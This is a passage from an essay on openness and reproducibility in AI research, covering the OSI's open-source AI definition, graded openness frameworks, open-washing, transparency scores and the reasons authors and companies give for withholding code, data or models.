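The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, released *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* in October 2024. Open-source software must come with its source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it. The OSI spent two years working out the equivalent for an AI system and settled on the parameters, the code for preparing the data and training the model, and "data information", all on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system.

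Data information means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024) reported that this was the most "hotly debated" part of the draft. What a developer has to provide depends on the kind of data, as the OSI explains:

- **Open data**, which anyone may copy and reshare: the data themselves
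- **Public data**, which others can inspect for as long as they stay online: full details of where to find them
- **Obtainable data**, which others can get, perhaps for a fee: full details of where to get them
- **Unshareable data**, such as patients' records: a description detailed enough for a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients

The rule is therefore stricter than the common summary that developers need only describe their data. But a developer can still withhold much of the data and call the system open source.

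The OSI's definition doesn't require all the training data, mainly for legal reasons. All Things Open, a site about open-source software, gives the example of EU copyright exceptions that allow developers to train on protected material but not to redistribute it. If the definition required all the data, nobody could build an open-source model from medical records, and the OSI expects that open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche. The OSI also cites volunteers who examined existing systems for it and suggested that people who want to modify a model need the training and data-processing code more than the data.

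Critics reply that reproducibility, transparency and security all suffer without public data, as Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports. The OSI answers that its software definition doesn't require full reproducibility either, but makes it possible. That answer is weak when the data can't be shared, because even a detailed description wouldn't let an outsider repeat the training on them.

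A good description of the 20,000 photographs in the moth paper would let another team collect its own moths and train a similar network. But the team couldn't discover from it that the same moths appear in both the training and test sets, unless the authors had noticed this and written it down. Someone who doubts a published claim needs the data, and the OSI's definition doesn't guarantee access to them, though the OSI is probably right about what a programmer needs to modify a model.

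Even so, few well-known models meet the standard. In the OSI's trials, volunteers passed five models or model families, including Google's T5 and two from non-profit groups, Pythia and OLMo. They failed Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral because of missing parts or restrictive terms. The OSI stresses that these results are not certifications. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) argues that the definition is valuable mainly because it takes a clear position on what is not open source, and these results fit that view.

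### Grades of openness

A yes-or-no definition of openness treats a model released with everything except its data the same as one released with only its weights. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, criticised this "one size fits all" approach in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*.

White and colleagues had already proposed a graded alternative in *The Model Openness Framework* (2024). They distinguish completeness, meaning how many parts of the model its developer releases, from openness, meaning whether the licences let others use, change and share those parts. A model can be complete but not open, for example if a company publishes everything but forbids commercial use. The framework has three classes, and each includes the requirements of the ones below it:

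- **Class III, Open Model:** the architecture, final weights, evaluation results and basic documentation, including a description of the data
- **Class II, Open Tooling:** also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data
- **Class I, Open Science:** also the training data, the data-processing code, the intermediate checkpoints and a research paper

Only a Class I release would let outsiders search the training data for test questions. Class III requires neither training code nor training data, so a company could truthfully advertise an "Open Model" that fails the OSI's definition. Because the classes are strictly ordered, a developer who published all the training data but not the evaluation code would stay in Class III, although most researchers would learn more from that release than from a typical Class II one.

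### Open-washing

In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) surveyed 45 text and image generators whose makers described them as open. They graded the models on 14 dimensions, from training data to documentation, without combining the grades into an overall class. In his summary *Towards meaningful open AI*, Liesenfeld (2024) concludes that "open-washing is widespread". He uses "open-washing" to mean marketing a model with words such as "open source" while withholding much of what outsiders would need to examine it. Companies also have a legal motive, because the EU's AI Act regulates open-source systems differently from others.

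Mistral (2025) released the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and wrote of "open-sourcing our models". Microsoft, which offers the model to its cloud customers, called it "fully open" and listed "reproducible results" among its advantages. But the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records no information about the data for pretraining or fine-tuning, and nobody outside Mistral could reproduce the model itself. Microsoft may have meant that a customer with a fixed copy of the weights can get the same answers next year, which is a real advantage over a commercial service.

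Defenders of partial release can point to how much people do with weights alone. Other organisations can host and modify the model, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes. Researchers can also keep a copy in case the company retires the model. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, had open weights.

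All of this is true, but it doesn't answer the charge of open-washing, which is about the label. A company can avoid that charge by writing "open weights" and listing what it has kept back. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's approach gives credit for partial releases. A contribution to juliaferraioli's discussion on the OSI's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, presents their survey and argues for a "composite and gradient approach", warning that a single definition gives corporate lobbyists a single target.

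### Four releases compared

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, develops OLMo so that others can study how a language model learns. When it released Olmo 3 in November 2025, it published the training data, the code and checkpoints from throughout training. Anyone who suspects that the model has seen a GSM8K problem can search the data for it. Two Swiss technical universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Mozilla describes a Swiss national model, evidently Apertus, whose makers released the weights, data and training code.

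Mistral and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released much larger models in autumn 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls Kimi K3.1 Pro "open-weight", and Mistral calls Large 4 "fully open-weight". Both descriptions are more accurate than Mistral's wording the year before, but the terms for Large 4 are more restrictive. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a German report on the release, Mistral replaced the standard licence with its own, under which the model is free unless someone sells hosting for it.

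| Release | Weights | Training code | Training data | Licence | Model Openness Framework (own classification) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Yes, with checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Standard open-source | Class I |
| Apertus | Yes, with checkpoints | Yes | Yes, partly as scripts that rebuild the dataset | Standard open-source | Class I, or close to it |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Parts of the infrastructure for its base model, Kimi K3 | Not among the announced parts | Moonshot's own | Class III at most |
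| Mistral Large 4 | Yes | Not among the announced parts | Not among the announced parts | Mistral's own, with limits on selling hosting | Class III at most |

The two companies' licences might also keep their models out of Class III, since the framework expects open licences. The models also differ in documentation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot published a technical report with Kimi K3, whereas Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in October 2026 with a detailed report still to come.

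Researchers who choose a fully open model give up some capability. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Researchers can trace what a moderately capable model learned from its data, or study the behaviour of a much stronger model without knowing what data it was trained on. Findings about the weaker model may not apply to the stronger one.

The standards of 2024 also look slightly dated given how companies now train their models. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, with reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". Mistral reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on a test of computer tasks from 28% to 41%. To repeat such work, another team would need the practice tasks, the simulated computers the model used to attempt them, and the programs that graded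 the attempts. A developer could publish all of the model's training text and still leave out most of this.

### Scoring what companies disclose

Some companies release almost nothing but describe their models in detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of openness. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 about the resources behind the company's flagship model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use it. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, the team used AI agents to help gather public information and checked their findings by hand.

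The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to produce its published scores, so the problem with GSM8K affects every company in the index.

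The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in the latest index, partly because of changes in the measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team introduced new indicators, made several others stricter, and added four companies, including the two with the lowest scores. The 2024 rise was also partly an effect of the method, since companies could submit new information for the first time that year.

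The addition of new companies can't explain why those already in the index did worse, though stricter indicators might. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. The most convincing evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gave figures in 2024 for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but did not in 2025.

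A company can score highly without giving outsiders access to anything, because only a few indicators concern access to artefacts such as the weights, training code or data. It can earn most of the points by answering questions. Wan and colleagues found that developers of open models scored higher on average, but IBM and AI21 Labs accounted for the difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which kept the weights of their flagship models private, averaged about 40 (own calculation from the published group averages).

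Researchers need both a model's weights and the company's disclosures about how it was made. The weights don't show how much energy the training used or what the company paid the people who labelled its data, so researchers depend on the company to disclose these. They can count the parameters in a file they have downloaded, but they usually have to take a disclosure on trust, such as the stated size of a dataset that nobody outside the company has seen.

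## When is it reasonable not to share?

Authors sometimes have good reasons to withhold code, data or models, but those reasons rarely apply to everything used in a paper. For example, a hospital that cannot publish its patients' scans can usually still publish the code used to analyse them.

Pineau and colleagues list four objections to the 2019 NeurIPS code policy. Three of them are possible grounds for withholding, namely confidential data, company software and computing cost. The fourth, that shared code may contain mistakes, doesn't justify exempting any particular author. Authors also complain about the time a release takes, and fear of misuse has become much more important since 2019.

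### Patients' data and the models trained on them

Patients who let a hospital use their scans for research have not agreed to have them published. Removing their names may not be enough to protect them, because an age, a date and a rare diagnosis can together identify someone. Nobody can recall a dataset once others have copied it. Pineau and colleagues accept this objection to sharing data in fields such as healthcare and finance. As a partial remedy, they suggest also running the experiment on a public dataset and reporting both results. Outsiders can then check whether the method works at all, but not whether it works on the original patients.

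The best-known dispute of this kind was over a breast-cancer screening model. In January 2020 McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, many of them at Google, published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* in *Nature*. They reported that their model made fewer mistakes on old mammograms than the radiologists who had originally read them. Its rate of false alarms was lower by 5.7 percentage points in American data and 1.2 in British data, and its rate of missed cancers was lower by 9.4 and 2.7 points. The team did not release its training code, saying it depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware.

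Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) argued in the same journal, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, that the missing code and details, including basic training settings, undermined the study's scientific value. They pointed to existing tools for packaging a program with the software it depends on.

McKinney and colleagues responded with an addendum that described the method more fully, but kept the model private. They warned that people might use it as a medical device without a regulator's approval, and that the law on liability for AI's mistakes was unsettled. They also argued that medical technology has to pay for itself, and that a model's parameters can reveal something about the data it was trained on.

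There is good evidence, at least for language models, that a model's parameters can reveal its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) got OpenAI's GPT-2 to produce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including names and phone numbers. They did this by querying the model, so offering a model only through an online service doesn't remove the risk. However, a model that only scores mammograms reveals much less with each answer.

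Haibe-Kains and colleagues had the stronger argument about code. The reasons in the reply mostly concern the trained model, and people could have learned from the training code even if it ran only inside Google. But outsiders could not have used the code alone to check whether the model beats radiologists, because they would still have lacked the American images. An independent hospital could test that claim by running Google's model on scans that Google has never seen, without anyone publishing the model or the scans.

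### What companies publish and what they keep

A company that pays for years of research may not want to give the result to its competitors. If a conference requires it to share, the company can choose not to publish, and readers then learn nothing from the research. Pineau and colleagues replied that many authors from industry submitted code in 2019, and that most reported having done so by the camera-ready deadline. Papers from industry also had a higher acceptance rate than papers from universities. These figures are reassuring, but they cover only the papers that companies submitted, not those they held back.

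Coakley and colleagues found no clear difference between industry and academia in their survey of 56,800 papers. They compared how often purely academic papers and papers with at least one industry author reported each of the seven items, at each conference and in each year. Academic papers reported the item more often in 177 of the 378 comparisons and industry papers in 200, with one tie, which is consistent with chance.

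That near-tie combines two different periods. Academic papers were better documented from 2014 to 2017, as earlier studies had also found, but industry papers have been better documented since 2018. Industry's share of papers has fallen from its peak between 2018 and 2021, which leads Coakley and colleagues to suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage. If so, companies could be documenting their published papers better while keeping more of their research secret. The comparison also counts a university paper with just one co-author at Google as an industry paper.

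Coakley and colleagues argue that sharing code reveals no further secrets if the paper already describes the method well enough to reproduce, though they concede that it could reduce authors' advantage in follow-up research. Their argument holds only for unusually complete papers. Even then, a rival without the code has to spend months writing it, and a company may want to protect that lead.

#### AlphaFold 3

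In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. The model predicts the shapes proteins form with other molecules, including potential drugs. The paper included detailed pseudocode but not the code itself. Researchers could use the model on a website, but only for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and a restricted choice of molecules.

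When *Nature* published AlphaFold3 without its code, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter objecting that they could not properly test the model or build on it. Pineau and colleagues had described access to code and data as a standard expectation at the *Nature* journals, so the exception looked like special treatment. *Nature*'s editors defended the decision in *AlphaFold3 — why did Nature publish it without its code?* (2024), arguing that companies do much of the world's research and often publish none of it, so journals should find ways to work with them. They also mentioned the risk that someone might use such a model to design dangerous molecules.

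DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. Academics could also request the weights for non-commercial use. By then Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had announced similar models. The published description was evidently good enough for well-funded competitors to work from, so withholding the code may have held back university laboratories more than it did them.

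A delayed release can be a sensible compromise if researchers commit to a date before publication. DeepMind kept a six-month head start, and academics eventually got most of what they had asked for. But during those months readers had to judge a much-publicised paper without being able to run the model freely, and DeepMind promised the release only after the complaints had begun.

### Computing cost and authors' time

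An experiment may be too expensive for others to rerun in full, but that is a poor reason to withhold the code, because they can still find errors by inspecting it. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in the civil-war studies by inspecting code and data. Researchers can also release the trained model, so that others can at least check its scores, and a small version of the experiment that finishes in minutes.

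The time that sharing takes is a more serious objection. A doctoral student who spends three weeks tidying code has three weeks less for the next paper, and may then have to answer strangers' questions for years. Barnes (2010) replied in *Publish your computer code* that code good enough to produce the results is good enough to release. Untidy code can still show how the authors split their data. Authors can also state that they offer no support, which takes almost no effort. AI agents can do much of the tidying, as they did for Wang and colleagues' improved releases.

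#### Do papers with code get more citations?

Authors might be more willing to spend the time if sharing brought them citations. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) found that papers with public code tended to be cited at a higher rate. *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints on citations* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2024) examined a much larger sample of about 122,000 articles, mostly from the life sciences, and allowed for many other differences between them. Posting a preprint was associated with about 20% more citations and putting data in a repository with about 4% more, but sharing code made no significant difference.

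Both findings may be right, because machine-learning researchers often need a runnable version of an older method to compare with their own. They are more likely to use the moth researchers' program as a baseline, and therefore to cite it, if they can install it in five minutes.

But, as with reviewers' scores, a link between code and citations would not show that the code caused the citations. Authors may put more effort into releasing code for a method they expect to be popular, or publish the code only after people start asking for it. A conference could test this by offering help with code releases to a random half of its accepted papers and comparing the two halves' citations a few years later.

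### Misuse and the case of GPT-2

Some research could help people do harm. Authors who withhold a model can still publish it later if they decide it is safe, but they can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The usual reply is that secrecy also keeps the work from people who could find its flaws or build defences, and that somebody else will often make the same discovery soon.

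In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but kept the full version private because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI first released a version with 124 million parameters, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model with 1.5 billion parameters in November. Between releases, it shared the larger versions with selected researchers and studied how people used the smaller ones.

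Two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-size model in August, after using roughly $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's secrecy therefore protected the public for about six months at most. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Many researchers came to see OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 as an overreaction or a publicity stunt. OpenAI (2025) itself, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, used GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" relative to a system's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later left the company, disagreed publicly. He thought that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but that OpenAI could not have known this in 2019. He is right that a harmless outcome doesn't make a precaution foolish. The precaution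 also had little downside, since everyone had the model within nine months.

### Withholding an attack on cryptography

The danger is clearer in a case from December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote in a joint statement that they had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose (Anthropic, 2026). They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

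Security researchers often report a flaw privately, give the software's maker time to fix it, and then publish. Here the flaw is in the mathematics, so users have to replace the algorithms, which takes much longer than installing an update. Even the two companies expect to take until the first half of 2027 to finish moving their own systems to newer, unaffected standards. The case for withholding a method is about as strong as it gets when replacement is this slow and an attacker with the method could start immediately.

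The same statement also shows why secrecy may not last. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third could too, and the companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They use this to argue for moving faster to the new standards and against slowing legitimate research.

Secrecy has also caused problems. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, Johnson (2026) calls the disclosure "messy and confusing". Neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected standards, or explained whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Without these details, people speculated that widely used encryption had collapsed and that banks might be vulnerable within weeks. If the algorithms had been named, there would have been less speculation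 and engineers would have known what to replace first. But attackers would also have known where to look for weaknesses, and AI can now do much of that searching.

Anthropic has published some work of this kind. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two attacks that the company published in July, both produced by Claude Mythos, a model it had not yet released. One is on a signature scheme called HAWK, and the other is on a deliberately weakened form of AES, a very common encryption standard. Anthropic has also published a paper on theoretical weaknesses in two of the newer algorithms. Johnson reports that these weaknesses are not serious enough to stop the algorithms from being used. Publishing these results helps cryptographers judge the algorithms and gives attackers little they can use. The companies appear to be deciding case by case, which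 is better than a blanket rule, although outsiders have to trust their judgement on whatever stays secret.

### Checking a result without the system behind it

Outsiders can verify the July attacks without Claude Mythos, because they can follow the published mathematics. They can also verify the AI-written proofs of 2026 without the models that wrote them. In October, for example, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long any program must take to solve certain logic problems. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so they could build on the result as well as check it.

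Most machine-learning claims can't be checked without access to the model. If a company reports that a private model solves 95% of a set of problems, outsiders can't confirm the figure. If the model produces a proof, others can check the proof itself, but they have to rely on the company's account of how the model found it, including how much help it had and how many attempts failed. Keeping a model private therefore matters much more for claims about its abilities than for claims about mathematics.

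Authors who can't publish a result may still be able to prove that they have it by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces other people that a statement is true without showing them why. A company could in principle prove that it has a program with certain properties while keeping the program secret. In *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Bischoff connects this technique with a quantum-computing breakthrough that Google kept secret to prevent misuse, and reports that the decision backfired. Such a proof can show that a company isn't bluffing, but it doesn't help anyone understand or improve the method.

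### Should the best paper have to be open?

A motion in June 2026 called for CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, to require the release of code and weights for its best papers. That year's winner was D4RT, a model from Google DeepMind, University College London and the University of Oxford that reconstructs moving three-dimensional scenes from video. *Seeing the 4th Dimension*, a blog post about the award by the software company Voxel51, notes that the weights were not yet public.

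Supporters of such a rule can argue that an award holds a paper up as an example for the field, so other researchers should be able to examine it closely. The rule would also affect very few papers, and authors who refused would lose a prize but keep their publication. Without the official release, other people have to redo the work. One GitHub project partially replicates D4RT using public datasets and a trained model called VGGT. VGGT had won the same award in 2025, and its authors had released the weights, which helped outsiders rebuild part of D4RT, the next winner.

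If only open research can win an award, judges who are supposed to pick the best work might have to choose something weaker because it is open. Academic co-authors could lose an honour because of their industrial partner's policy. Some models contain private data or could be dangerous, and a rule without exceptions would exclude them whatever their scientific merit.

The case for making awards conditional on release seems stronger for code than for weights, since releasing weights raises more privacy and misuse problems. A conference would also need to announce the rule before authors submit, so that university and company partners could agree on a release in advance. The changes listed in CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* include new limits on submissions and a required statement on the use of language models, but no condition on awards.

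### Share or explain

Coakley and colleagues propose a milder rule under which all authors share by default and those who cannot "should be asked to state why". They don't expect all data to become public, because some is rightly private. They are mainly concerned with the 27% of empirical papers in 2024 that used open data but did not share code, since privacy is rarely a reason to withhold code.

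The rule is useful only if authors explain separately why each artefact is missing and say what they offer in its place. The moth researchers could give a good or bad explanation based on any of the usual reasons.

| Ground | Too vague to judge | Specific enough to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | "The data are confidential" | Some photographs show volunteers' homes; the code and results on a public insect dataset are available |
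| Intellectual property | "Company policy" | One library belongs to a company; a version of the code without it gives 92.8% |
| Computing cost | "Too expensive to repeat" | Training took 600 processor-hours; the trained network and a ten-minute test are available |
| Authors' time | "Code available on request" | The code is untidy and comes without support, but it is the code that gave 93% |
| Misuse | "Safety concerns" | Collectors could use the coordinates to find a rare species, so the released data leave them out |

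A promise to share on request deserves particular suspicion. The journal *Science* expects its authors to satisfy reasonable requests for data and code. In *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018) tested this policy on 204 papers and could obtain the materials for only 44% of them.

Reviewers also can't check many explanations for not sharing. For example, they can't tell whether a company's lawyers really refused permission, or whether the authors ever asked. When authors withhold something because it could be misused, a full explanation might itself reveal the danger, so a conference may need a few trusted people to read it in confidence.

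The hardest decision is how to treat papers that give a weak reason for not sharing. If a conference accepts every reason, sharing remains voluntary and authors have an extra form to fill in, which they will soon learn to complete with a stock answer. Rejecting papers for weak reasons will probably lead some companies to stop submitting, though there is little evidence on how many.
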